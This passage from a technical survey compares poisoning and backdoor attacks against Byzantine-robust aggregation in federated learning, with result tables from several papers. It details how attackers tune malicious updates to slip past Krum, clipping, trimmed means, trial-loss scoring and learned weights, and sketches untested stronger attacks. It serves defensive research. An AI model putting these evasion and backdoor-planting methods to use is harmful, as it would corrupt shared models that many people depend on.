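Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) introduced the first attacks of this kind in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. The attacker works out which way each parameter would move without an attack, then pushes it the other way. Against Krum, the attacker starts with a large step and keeps halving it until Krum selects the attacker's vector. Against the trimmed mean and the median, the attacker chooses values based on the largest and smallest honest value of each parameter. When Fang and colleagues trained a neural network on MNIST with Krum, the attack raised its error rate from 11% to 75%.

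Halving stops at the first step that works, which may be little more than half the largest one. In the example above, it would go from 8 to 4 and stop, although 5 also works. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr search more finely and choose the direction to suit the task. They consider three directions: the reverse of the honest mean, the reverse of its signs, and the negative of the honest standard deviations, which is the direction ALIE uses. Against Krum, pushing along the reversed mean reduced a model's accuracy to that of random guessing on Purchase, a dataset with 100 classes, but improved accuracy on MNIST.

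| Rule and dataset | Loss under Fang and colleagues' attack | Loss under Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Krum, MNIST | 20.5 | 33.9 |
| Trimmed mean, MNIST | 1.2 | 11.0 |
| Trimmed mean, Purchase | 1.8 | 23.4 |
| Median, Purchase | 0.2 | 11.0 |

*Accuracy lost in percentage points, with 20% of the workers malicious.*

A defender who had tested the trimmed mean on Purchase with the older attack would have expected to lose two points instead of 23.

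Fang and colleagues had also proposed defences against their own attacks. The server computes the aggregate with and without each update, checks both results on validation data, and discards the updates that do the most harm. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found a simple way around this, in which several attackers send enormous vectors. If the server's aggregation rule removes all of these vectors, leaving one out changes the aggregate hardly more than leaving out an honest update, so all workers get similar scores. The server then keeps some of the enormous vectors, and they ruin the model. Against a trimmed-mean version of the defence, this attack reduced accuracy to random guessing on every dataset and model tested.

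Newer defences often combine clipping with filtering. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) designs updates to get past the particular clip or filter, and reports that this breaks these defences too.

### Min-max and min-sum

An attacker who doesn't know the rule can't simulate it. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's answer is to stay inside the cloud of honest vectors, since most rules remove or weaken vectors that lie outside it. They propose two limits on $\gamma$. In the **min-max** attack, the malicious vector's largest distance from any honest vector must not exceed the largest distance between two honest vectors:

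$$\max_i\lVert u-g_i\rVert\le\max_{i,j}\lVert g_i-g_j\rVert.$$

The **min-sum** attack uses sums of squared distances:

$$\sum_i\lVert u-g_i\rVert^2\le\max_i\sum_j\lVert g_i-g_j\rVert^2.$$

The second condition can be simplified because, for any $u$, the sum on the left equals the number of honest vectors times $\lVert u-\bar g\rVert^2$, plus a term that doesn't depend on $u$. The sum on the right has the same form, with $g_i$ in place of $u$. So min-sum lets the attackers go exactly as far from the mean as the most distant honest worker.

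In the seven-worker example, the attackers send 3, the lowest honest value, under both attacks. The server's average falls by 0.57 to 4.43, whereas attackers who know the threshold shift it by 1.43.

These limits can also be too cautious. If the attackers push straight against the honest mean, they send

$$u=\left(1-\frac{\gamma}{\lVert\bar g\rVert}\right)\bar g,$$

which points backwards only if $\gamma$ is greater than the length of $\bar g$. After many local training steps, federated workers' updates can be long and mostly agree. If the mean has length 10 and the most distant worker is 8 away from it, min-sum sends $0.2\,\bar g$, which still helps training. *FedReview* (2024) found both attacks ineffective in practical federated learning for this reason, even when the server used no defence. Earlier tests had mostly used single gradients or updates from a few steps. An experiment that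 relies on min-max or min-sum with long local training may therefore make a defence look good when the attack is simply too weak.

### Divide-and-conquer

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also proposed a defence called divide-and-conquer. It relies on the fact that malicious updates can only do damage if they shift the average in some direction, and this stretches the whole set of updates along that direction. In each round, the server does the following:

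1. It reduces the updates to fewer dimensions, because the full calculation would take too long.
2. It finds the direction in which they vary most.
3. It measures how far each update lies along that direction.
4. It removes a fixed fraction of the updates, those furthest out, and averages the rest.

Examining parameters together can expose attacks that coordinate-wise rules miss. A shift of 0.25 standard deviations is too small to notice in any one parameter. But over 1,000 parameters with independent noise, the shifts add up to $0.25\times\sqrt{1000}$, or about 7.9 standard deviations, along a single direction.

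Shejwalkar and Houmansadr then used the same framework to design an attack against their own defence, divide-and-conquer. It did more damage than any other attack on three datasets, but the damage was small. Divide-and-conquer reduced the largest accuracy loss from 36.8 points under earlier rules to 6.1 on CIFAR-10, from 11.6 to 1.8 on Purchase and from 4.4 to 1.9 on MNIST.

In these three tests, all workers had similar data, as the theoretical guarantee requires. On handwriting data that differed between workers, the defence had a clear advantage only against attackers who couldn't see the honest updates. The defender must also choose the fraction to remove, which amounts to guessing the number of attackers.

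### Fixed and searched strengths against the same defence

In *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both*, Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2024) varied ALIE's strength $z$ while keeping the defences the same. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, and worker momentum of $\beta=0.9$. The ALIE formula gives $z=0.25$ for these worker counts. Bulyan, one of the defences, first selects vectors as Krum does and then applies a kind of trimmed mean.

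| Defence | $z=0.25$ | $z=0.5$ | $z=1$ | $z=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centered clipping | 82 | 66 | 50 | 50 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.7 | 36.4 | 47.9 | 45.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 55.8 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 87.4 |
| Bulyan | 47.1 | 47.4 | 32.8 | 86.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 45.4 | 39.4 | 48.3 | 47.5 |
| Geometric median | 48 | 50 | 54 | 52 |

*Accuracy in percent under ALIE, with similar data on every worker. Without an attack, accuracy is about 88%.*

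Centered clipping looks much better than the other rules at the attack strength the formula gives, but at four times that strength its accuracy is 50% and it no longer has an advantage. The trimmed mean loses 36 points of accuracy when $z$ doubles.

Multi-Krum accepts every malicious vector at $z=1$ and none at $z=1.5$. A rough calculation shows where the limit lies. Let $N$ be the typical distance of an honest vector from the honest mean. With many parameters, the squared distance between two honest vectors is about $2N^2$, and between a malicious and an honest vector it is about $(1+z^2)N^2$. Each worker's score is the sum of its 18 smallest squared distances. For an attacker, four of these are zero because the other attackers send the same vector, so the score is $14(1+z^2)N^2$. An honest worker scores about $36N^2$ once $z$ is at least 1. The attackers' vectors therefore have the lower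 scores until

$$14(1+z^2)=36,$$

which gives $z\approx1.25$. An attacker who knows the rule can stay just below this.

The same experiments included min-sum and min-max, which recompute the strength in every round.

| Defence | ALIE, fixed | IPM, fixed | Min-sum | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centered clipping | 80.7 / 59.7 | 85.8 / 83.3 | 55.5 / 38.1 | 40.3 / 34.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8 / 42.1 | 84.9 / 77.9 | 47.5 / 32.5 | 42.9 / 18.0 |
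| Multi-Krum | 55.8 / 49.7 | 83.8 / 73.2 | 55.1 / 27.2 | 61.6 / 86.9 |
| Bulyan | 47.1 / 34.7 | 70.0 / 46.3 | 41.1 / 21.6 | 67.2 / 82.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 45.1 / 34.5 | 54.5 / 61.9 | 47.6 / 26.1 | 48.0 / 26.0 |
| Geometric median | 48.7 / 32.9 | 66.4 / 66.4 | 49.4 / 26.8 | 48.7 / 30.2 |

*Accuracy in percent with similar data / different data on each worker. Averages of three runs.*

Min-max cuts the accuracy of centered clipping to half of what it is under fixed ALIE. That is slightly below the 47% left by relocated orthogonal perturbation, even though the latter targets centered clipping's reference point. Against the two medians, searching for the best attack strength does no more damage than fixed ALIE on similar data, because fixed ALIE is already close to the best of these attacks.

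Min-max almost completely fails against Multi-Krum when workers hold different data. The honest vectors are then so spread out that min-max allows a step too large for Multi-Krum to accept. An attacker who knew the defence was Multi-Krum would see the rejection in a simulation and take a smaller step.

The software library ByzFL makes such simulations routine. González and colleagues added Opt-ALIE and Opt-IPM, versions of ALIE and IPM that try a list of strengths in every round, as the attackers did in the tests of ARC. The test of scaled gradients against SafeguardSGD was a crude form of the same search, since it tried only two values. Trying a list is more reliable than repeated halving when the damage rises and falls more than once as the strength increases, but the best strength may lie between the listed values or outside their range.

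The ALIE results for the trimmed mean also suggest that the largest shift in one round isn't always the most harmful over a whole run. A larger $z$ generally moves the rule's output further from the honest mean, yet accuracy was lowest at $z=0.5$ and higher at 1 and 1.5. Results under ALIE varied considerably between runs, so chance may explain part of the gap, but an attacker could check by training a few models in advance.

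### One client at the norm bound

Norm-bounding is clipping at a fixed length $\eta$, followed by a plain average. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, tested it against backdoor attackers who know the rule, its settings and all honest updates. The largest accepted step needs no search here. The attacker trains a malicious update $u$ and sends

$$u'=\eta\,\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert},$$

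which is as long as the server allows. A single such client among 20 planted a backdoor that worked on 90% of inputs with the trigger, while accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images stayed at 88%.

One malicious client in 20 has little weight in the average, but it can push the model towards the backdoor every round, and the honest clients' updates do little to oppose it because their data contain no triggers. Lowering the threshold $\eta$ weakens the attack but also shortens the honest updates. Fenaux and colleagues found that one malicious client was enough to plant the backdoor at every threshold that left the model usable.

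They built similar attacks for other defences. Against Krum, the attacker moves the malicious update towards the honest mean until Krum selects it, using up to ten rounds of halving to find the limit. Median of means averages random groups of updates and takes the median of the group averages, so the attacker sends hugely enlarged updates that drag their groups to one side. Multi-Metrics scores updates by three measures of distance and keeps the best 30%. The attacker trains the malicious model to improve its own score and worsen the honest models' scores. FLAME filters updates by angle, clips them to the median length and adds noise. The attacker trains an update that satisfies the first two steps and is strong enough to survive the noise.

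Fenaux and colleagues argue that all these defences stop updates that deviate strongly from the honest ones but let small deviations through. Fine-tuning the model on clean data has the opposite weakness, because it removes weak backdoors but leaves strong ones. So they combine the two. After aggregation, the server fine-tunes the model on 2,000 clean images, clipping the gradients to keep training stable.

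| Defence | Attackers needed | Backdoor success | Attackers needed, with fine-tuning | Backdoor success | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1 | 99.6 | 1 | 87.5 | 79.0 |
| Norm-bounding | 1 | 90.5 | 4 | 67.9 | 83.5 |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3 | more than 8 | 26.9 | 76.0 |
| Median of means | 2 | 99.8 | 2 | 84.7 | 79.1 |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6 | more than 8 | 13.7 | 74.9 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9 | more than 8 | 35.5 | 79.6 |

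*Smallest number of attackers among 20 clients that breaks each defence on CIFAR-10, with success and accuracy in percent. The last two columns refer to the version with fine-tuning. "More than 8" means that eight attackers, the most tested, didn't break it.*

Three combinations were unbroken by eight attackers, and the result held on MNIST and with different data on each client. A combination counts as unbroken if the backdoor works less than half the time, so one with a backdoor success rate of 35.5% still qualifies. The server also needs clean data.

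A more serious limitation is that the attacks on the combined defences target only the filter. Fenaux and colleagues argue that an attack that is optimal against the filter is also optimal against the filter plus fine-tuning, because both depend on how far the update deviates. But two updates of the same length can differ in how well they survive fine-tuning. An attacker with full knowledge could simulate the fine-tuning and choose the more durable backdoor. Until someone tests such an attack, the evidence for the combination is weaker than the evidence against its parts.

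### Attackers who tune their own training

Attackers can also search for the best way to train their malicious models. Lachnit and Karame chose one group of settings for the honest workers, including a learning rate of 0.15, ten local passes over the data and batches of 32, and kept it for all four backdoor attacks. Malicious workers then tuned their own training in response. A greedy attacker picks the best value for each setting separately, while a stronger one tunes all the settings together with an evolutionary search.

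| Attack and defence | Settings from the original papers | Greedy attacker | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3FL, FoolsGold | 95.0 | 52.5 | 72.8 |
| Chameleon, no defence | 72.3 | 10.6 | 12.3 |
| FCBA, FoolsGold | 39.4 | 22.1 | 23.5 |
| DarkFed, Bulyan | 11.2 | 11.2 | 11.4 |

*Backdoor success in percent during the attack. The last two columns use the recommended honest settings.*

The honest settings limit three of the attacks even when the attackers respond. For A3FL, however, the joint search achieves 20 points more than the greedy search, so a defender who had tested only against greedy attackers would have greatly overestimated the protection. Lachnit and Karame chose the honest settings using greedy attackers because the joint search takes much more computing time. Other honest settings might therefore do better against the joint search.

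### How much the attacker has to know

Real attackers don't see the honest workers' updates and may not know the defence. *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) calls the full-knowledge assumption strong and impractical. Fang and colleagues use the assumption to estimate the most damage an attacker could do, but acknowledge that it has limited applicability because the data are spread over many devices.

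An attacker could plausibly know the aggregation rule, since a company may publish it to gain trust. A company may also keep the rule secret, but secrecy seems to give little protection. In one of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's CIFAR-10 comparisons, attackers who saw no honest updates cut accuracy by 45.6 points if they knew the rule and by 44.5 if they didn't. The ALIE attack, also without access to honest updates, cut it by 30.0 points.

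Honest updates are harder to obtain, but attackers can estimate them by training honestly on their own data. Using these estimates sometimes makes attacks considerably weaker. Against Krum on MNIST, it reduced the loss caused by the attack from 33.9 to 24.1 points. In tests by Özfatura and colleagues, however, attackers using only local data did at least as much damage as those who knew the honest updates. The estimate should work best when all workers have similar data.

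Every worker knows the model's architecture, and Özfatura and colleagues used this to build an attack for attackers who don't know which defence they face. It shifts most parameters by the small amount given by the ALIE formula, but shifts about 0.5% of them, chosen as sensitive by a method for shrinking neural networks, by 1.5 standard deviations. If all parameters are equally noisy, the vector's distance from the honest mean rises only from 0.25 to 0.27 times that of a typical honest vector, which makes little difference to a distance-based filter. Under Multi-Krum, accuracy fell to about 16%, compared with 56% under ALIE. Against the most effective version with a fixed strength, none of the eight defences kept accuracy above 60% when the workers' data were similar, or above 23% when they differed.

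Attackers may not need to cooperate, since *XFED* (2026) presents a collusion-free poisoning attack on robust aggregation. Computing power isn't much of an obstacle either. With 25 workers, min-max took 32 milliseconds per round on a data-centre graphics card, compared with half a millisecond for ALIE.

Fenaux and colleagues justify assuming a full-knowledge attacker by analogy with cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows everything except the key. A defence that fails against such an attacker may still be good enough against an ordinary participant, but tests with less-informed attackers suggest that defences often do only slightly better against them. The assumed share of malicious workers is more doubtful, because most of these experiments let the attacker control a fifth of the workers, far more than one person could control in a very large network.

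## Defences that choose their own settings during training

An attacker who knows a threshold can stay just inside it. Some servers therefore choose the threshold only after the updates arrive, as ARC does with its clipping length. Other defences of this kind score each update on data the server trusts, pick one of several aggregation rules, or learn a weight for every worker along with the model. All of them rely on something the attacker might corrupt, such as a score or a reported loss.

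### Scoring updates on trusted data

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, who also devised IPM, introduced this method in *Zeno* (2018), one of the rivals in the SafeguardSGD tests. The server keeps a few clean examples and computes a trial loss $\hat f$ on them. It gives a worker's gradient $g$ the score

$$\hat f(x)-\hat f(x-\gamma g)-\rho\lVert g\rVert^2.$$

The server scores each worker's update by how much it reduces the loss on the server's own data, minus a penalty for the update's length. It discards the $b$ workers with the lowest scores and averages the rest. Since a worker's score doesn't depend on what other workers send, the method can work even if most workers are Byzantine. But $b$ is again a guess at the number of attackers.

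A ranking also requires all the updates at once. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno++*, adapted the score to systems in which workers report at different times. The server rescales each gradient to the length of $v$, its own gradient on the trusted data, and accepts it if

$$\gamma\langle v,g\rangle-\rho\lVert g\rVert^2\ge-\gamma\epsilon.$$

This removes $b$ but leaves $\rho$ and $\epsilon$. As $g$ and $v$ now have the same length, the condition limits the angle $\theta$ between them:

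$$\cos\theta\ge\frac{\rho}{\gamma}-\frac{\epsilon}{\lVert v\rVert^2}.$$

With a fixed $\epsilon>0$, the test weakens as $v$ shrinks during training. Once $\lVert v\rVert^2$ falls below $\epsilon/(1+\rho/\gamma)$, the server accepts even an exactly reversed gradient. The steps are short by then, but the defender still has to tune $\epsilon$ to the task. The convergence proof also assumes that the trusted data resemble the training data.

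*Bant*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, turns scores into weights and so needs no $b$. In each round the server does the following:

1. It computes $d_i=\hat f(x)-\hat f(x-\gamma g_i)$, the drop in trial loss from worker $i$'s gradient alone.
2. It updates the worker's weight to
$$w_{i,t}=(1-\beta)\,w_{i,t-1}+\beta\,\frac{\max(d_i,0)}{\sum_j\max(d_j,0)}.$$
3. It takes a step along the weighted sum of the gradients, leaving out any gradient that would not lower the trial loss.

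Suppose three workers start with weights of 1/3, $\beta$ is 0.5, and the drops are 0.06, 0.02 and −0.10. The new weights are 0.54, 0.29 and 0.17. The third worker's gradient doesn't count this round, but the worker keeps half its old weight. This helps honest workers who draw a bad batch, but also attackers, who can return in the next round with a gradient that lowers the trial loss very slightly.

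AutoBant searches directly for the best weights. Its variant, SimBant, compares the predictions of each worker's updated model with those of a model the server updated itself.

According to *Bant*, Zeno's convergence proof wrongly treats the loss on a random sample as an unbiased estimate of the true loss. That would be valid for a model chosen before the sample was drawn, but Zeno's server uses the same sample to choose the model. Bant's guarantee has an error term of roughly $1/N$ for $N$ trusted examples and another for differences between the honest workers' data, and more training doesn't remove either. The theorem for the basic method also requires a convex trial loss, which rules out neural networks, but AutoBant's theorem allows non-convex losses.

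### Results with many attackers

The main experiment in *Bant* trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 rounds, with 10 workers and 500 trusted images. The paper lists its settings once per dataset, not once per attack. The IPM attack used a strength of 0.5.

| Attack (attackers among 10) | Bant | AutoBant | SimBant | Zeno | Centered clipping with mixing | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 90.6 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 91.5 | 90.2 |
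| Sign-flipping (4) | 85.6 | 83.9 | 85.2 | 83.8 | 82.3 | 62.4 |
| ALIE (4) | 85.6 | 88.2 | 87.8 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Label-flipping (5) | 86.1 | 88.4 | 85.5 | 15.6 | 88.7 | 20.7 |
| Random gradients (5) | 84.6 | 89.8 | 86.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| IPM (5) | 75.1 | 84.7 | 82.7 | 10.0 | 92.3 | 83.2 |
| Sign-flipping (6) | 84.6 | 78.3 | 82.7 | 41.0 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| IPM (7) | 72.5 | 66.6 | 62.3 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |

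*Accuracy in percent, with similar data on every worker.*

The three new methods are the only ones in the table that never collapse. But in five of the seven attacks at least half the workers are Byzantine, and centered clipping has no guarantee in that case. Zeno discarded three workers in every run, although each run had between four and seven attackers. Under IPM with five attackers, Bant did worse than no defence, because the plain average still points in the right direction, though at a quarter of the proper length.

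A second experiment shows how much Zeno's $b$ matters. Five workers, representing five hospitals, trained a model to detect atrial fibrillation in electrocardiograms. Under four attacks, Zeno's G-mean (the square root of sensitivity times specificity) was at most 0.17 with $b=2$ and at least 0.94 with $b=3$, which is as good as Bant. With $b=4$ it dropped to 0.74 under label-flipping. Even setting $b$ to the exact number of attackers can fail, as $b=2$ did against two ALIE attackers.

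The hospital experiment is also a better test than the CIFAR-10 experiment of whether the trusted data must be representative. The hospital server's 100 trusted records came from an outside public dataset, while the trusted CIFAR-10 images came from the same dataset as the workers' images. In the hospital experiment, Bant and SimBant stayed above 0.94 under all four attacks, but AutoBant fell to 0.79 under label-flipping.

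AutoBant has another setting, the number of steps in its search for weights. Under ALIE, accuracy rose from 56.5% with 15 steps to 83.3% with 60, then fell to 71.5% with 75 because the search relied too heavily on one worker. The table gives 88.2%, which doesn't match the 71.5% even though 75 is supposedly the standard number of steps. AutoBant also failed to converge with only 100 trusted images, while the other two methods remained stable.

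### Fooling the trial loss

None of these attacks was designed to exploit the trial loss, but the formula suggests how an attacker could. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the second matters only for a class missing from the trusted data. The trial loss is $x_1^2/2$, the model is at (10, 0), and the learning rate is 0.1. Four honest workers each send the gradient (10, 0), which lowers the trial loss by 9.5. An attacker sends (100, 1,000,000), which lowers it by 50. If all five weights start at 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the attacker's weight rises to 0.38, and the second parameter moves by about 38,000.

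Zeno's penalty on length would stop this vector, but Bant doesn't have one. Clipping would also help, but it brings back a threshold, and the attacker could still push the second parameter a little every round.

Real trial losses have similar gaps. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, and 500 images have at most 500 independent gradients. A small parameter change at right angles to all of them leaves the trial loss almost unchanged. The attacker needs the trusted data, or something close to them, to find such a change. In the hospital experiment, the trusted data came from a dataset that anyone could have downloaded. A backdoor attacker may need even less, because clean examples contain no triggers. This is only an argument, and it would take an experiment to show how much damage such attacks do to a real network.

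### Choosing among several rules

A server can also use trusted data to choose between aggregation rules. In *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) consider a server that knows neither the attack nor the number of attackers. Their first method, Hybrid-R, runs every rule $F_j$ in a given set on the same updates and keeps the result with the lowest loss on a reference dataset:

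$$j^*=\arg\min_j \hat f\bigl(x-\gamma F_j(g_1,\dots,g_n)\bigr).$$

The candidates include centered clipping, Krum, the trimmed mean and divide-and-conquer, along with newer filters.

Hybrid-NR needs no reference data. It feeds the outputs of all the candidate rules into a final rule, by default FreqFed, which groups vectors by their low-frequency components and averages the largest group. In Yue and colleagues' formula, every candidate rule receives the original updates, so only the final rule works on cleaned vectors. This differs from their comparison to signal filters in series, where each filter cleans the output of the last.

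Neither method removes the settings inside the candidate rules. Centered clipping still has a radius, and FreqFed needs a minimum group size. Krum, the trimmed mean and divide-and-conquer all require the number of attackers, which the server is assumed not to know. Hybrid-R can ignore a rule that fails because a setting was guessed badly, but at least one candidate rule has to work.

Yue and colleagues tested both methods with 30 workers on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of smartphone movements, with different data on each worker and 100 reference examples. The attacks were IPM, min-max, relocated orthogonal perturbation, sign-flipping and two backdoor attacks, 3DFed and Neurotoxin. No single rule was best throughout. On the two image datasets, the average accuracy loss over all attacks stayed well below 10 points for both hybrids, even when 30% to 50% of the workers were attackers.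 Yue and colleagues also report that neither hybrid failed catastrophically under any one attack, which matters because an average can hide a bad case.

They also let attackers combine methods or switch between them, which few other experiments do. FreqFed withstood Neurotoxin and IPM separately but failed when half the attackers used one and half the other. Both hybrids withstood this combination, as well as attackers who alternated between two methods from round to round. The hybrids took more computing time, however. On CIFAR-10, Hybrid-R took 1.33 seconds per aggregation, compared with 0.30 for Krum.

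### An attack on the hybrids

Yue and colleagues then designed an attack, TrapSetter, against their own defences. In each round, an attacker does the following:

1. It trains honestly on its own data to estimate the next model.
2. It tries a grid of nearby models, moving from the estimate along the reversed honest update and along a random direction.
3. It picks the model with the lowest accuracy within a chosen radius.
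4. It sends the update that would bring a plain average to that model.

In the TrapSetter attack, each attacker picks its own radius and scaling factor at random, which makes the malicious updates harder to group together. When 30% to 50% of participants were attackers, TrapSetter lowered Hybrid-R's accuracy by 5 to 15 percentage points more than the other attacks did. A larger reference dataset reduced the damage.

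A stronger attack than TrapSetter is possible, since TrapSetter targets a plain average and doesn't simulate the server's choice of rule. An attacker with reference data similar to the server's could run all the candidate rules and predict which one the server will pick. Hybrid-R limits such an attacker because it chooses the result with the lowest loss on the reference data. The attacker must therefore either spoil every candidate or make a harmful result look good on that data.

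The second option is plausible with 100 examples. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy on 100 examples has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Comparing all candidates on the same examples cancels some of this noise, but the server makes a new choice every round, and small errors in the attacker's favour can add up. Hybrid-R did worse than Hybrid-NR under the min-max attack on CIFAR-10, and Yue and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to the reference data. Hybrid-NR avoids this problem but depends on most candidate rules not failing in the same way. If an attack defeats several similar rules at once, their outputs could form the largest group.

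### Learning the workers' weights

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, do without trusted data and let the workers report their own losses. Their method, FedLAW, solves

$$\min_{x,w}\sum_i w_i f_i(x),$$

where $f_i$ is worker $i$'s loss. The weights must add up to 1, none may exceed a cap $t$, and at most $s$ may be nonzero. A round has two exchanges:

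1. The workers send gradients $g_i$, and the server takes a tentative step with the old weights.
2. The workers evaluate the tentative model and return their losses $\tilde f_i$ and new gradients $\tilde g_i$.
3. The server computes
$$h_i=w_i+\beta\Bigl(\alpha\Bigl\langle g_i,\sum_j w_j\tilde g_j\Bigr\rangle-\tilde f_i\Bigr),$$
with $\alpha$ for the learning rate.
4. It keeps the $s$ workers with the highest $h_i$ and adjusts their values to satisfy the limits on the weights.
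5. It goes back to the original model and takes the real step with the new weights.

A worker therefore gains weight by reporting a low loss and by sending a gradient that agrees with the group's.

FedLAW had little freedom to learn weights in the experiments. Parsa and colleagues set $s$ to the true number of honest workers and $t$ to $1/(s-10)$. With 200 workers and 80 attackers, $s$ is 120 and $t$ is 1/110, so at least 110 workers must have nonzero weight, and no weight can be more than about 9% above an equal share of 1/120. In practice the method mainly selects which workers to exclude, and it still uses $f$. When $f$ is unknown, they suggest starting with $s=n$ and lowering it gradually, which makes $s$ another setting to tune.

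The results below are for MNIST with 40% attackers and very different data on each worker. In the mixed attack, some attackers reverse their gradients while others send randomly altered models.

| Defence | Label-flipping | Reversed gradient | Backdoor | Mixed | ALIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedLAW | 87.5 | 87.4 | 87.9 | 87.5 | 70.1 |
| Bulyan | 87.5 | 83.8 | 33.9 | 85.5 | 21.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 71.2 | 52.4 | 74.5 | 76.1 | 56.7 |
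| Centered clipping | 54.5 | 10.0 | 81.5 | 10.0 | 81.6 |
| Plain average | 56.1 | 10.0 | 79.7 | 68.3 | 84.2 |

*Accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.*

FedLAW has the highest worst-case accuracy in the table, 70.1% compared with 52.4% for the trimmed mean. It may not have achieved this with one setting, because Parsa and colleagues list a grid of values for $\beta$ rather than a single value for all attacks. In their sensitivity test, accuracy on MNIST stayed between 82% and 88% as $\beta$ varied from 0.00001 to 0.01, which is reassuring, but the test covered only label-flipping.

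Under ALIE, FedLAW did 14 points worse than no defence, possibly because of how it selects workers. ALIE's vectors lie near the honest mean, so they match the group better than the gradient of an honest worker with unusual data. If all 80 attackers are selected, they make up two thirds of the 120 workers kept, compared with 40% of the workers in a plain average.

### Lying about the loss

FedLAW's attackers can also report false losses. If two workers have equal weights, attacker $j$ ranks at least as high as honest worker $i$ when

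$$\alpha\Bigl\langle g_j-g_i,\sum_k w_k\tilde g_k\Bigr\rangle+\tilde f_i-\tilde f_j\ge0.$$

An attacker can under-report its loss to make up for a gradient that points the wrong way. Parsa and colleagues argue that an outlier test would catch a big lie, and that a small one works only briefly, because the attacker's growing weight makes the conflict with the honest gradients more obvious. When they tested such an attack on the selection procedure, the attackers' weights still fell to nearly zero, but later.

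The outcome probably depends on how much the attacker understates its loss. At the learning rate of 0.01 used in the experiments, if all the vectors in the formula have length 1, the penalty for a fully reversed gradient is only 0.02 relative to a perfectly aligned one. Reporting a loss 0.02 too low would cancel this penalty, and an outlier test would be unlikely to detect it. As gradients shrink, even smaller understatements are enough.

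An attacker could also send ALIE's vectors, which incur little or no penalty, while reporting a slightly low loss. The 14-point drop under ALIE suggests that attacks that follow the honest direction can do considerable harm, although Parsa and colleagues consider them too weak for that.

A malicious worker might also succeed by behaving honestly at first. The weights typically settle within 20 rounds, and the convergence proof requires $\beta$ to shrink towards zero during training. A server that met this requirement would adjust its weights more and more slowly, so the worker could keep its weight for many rounds after it began to attack.
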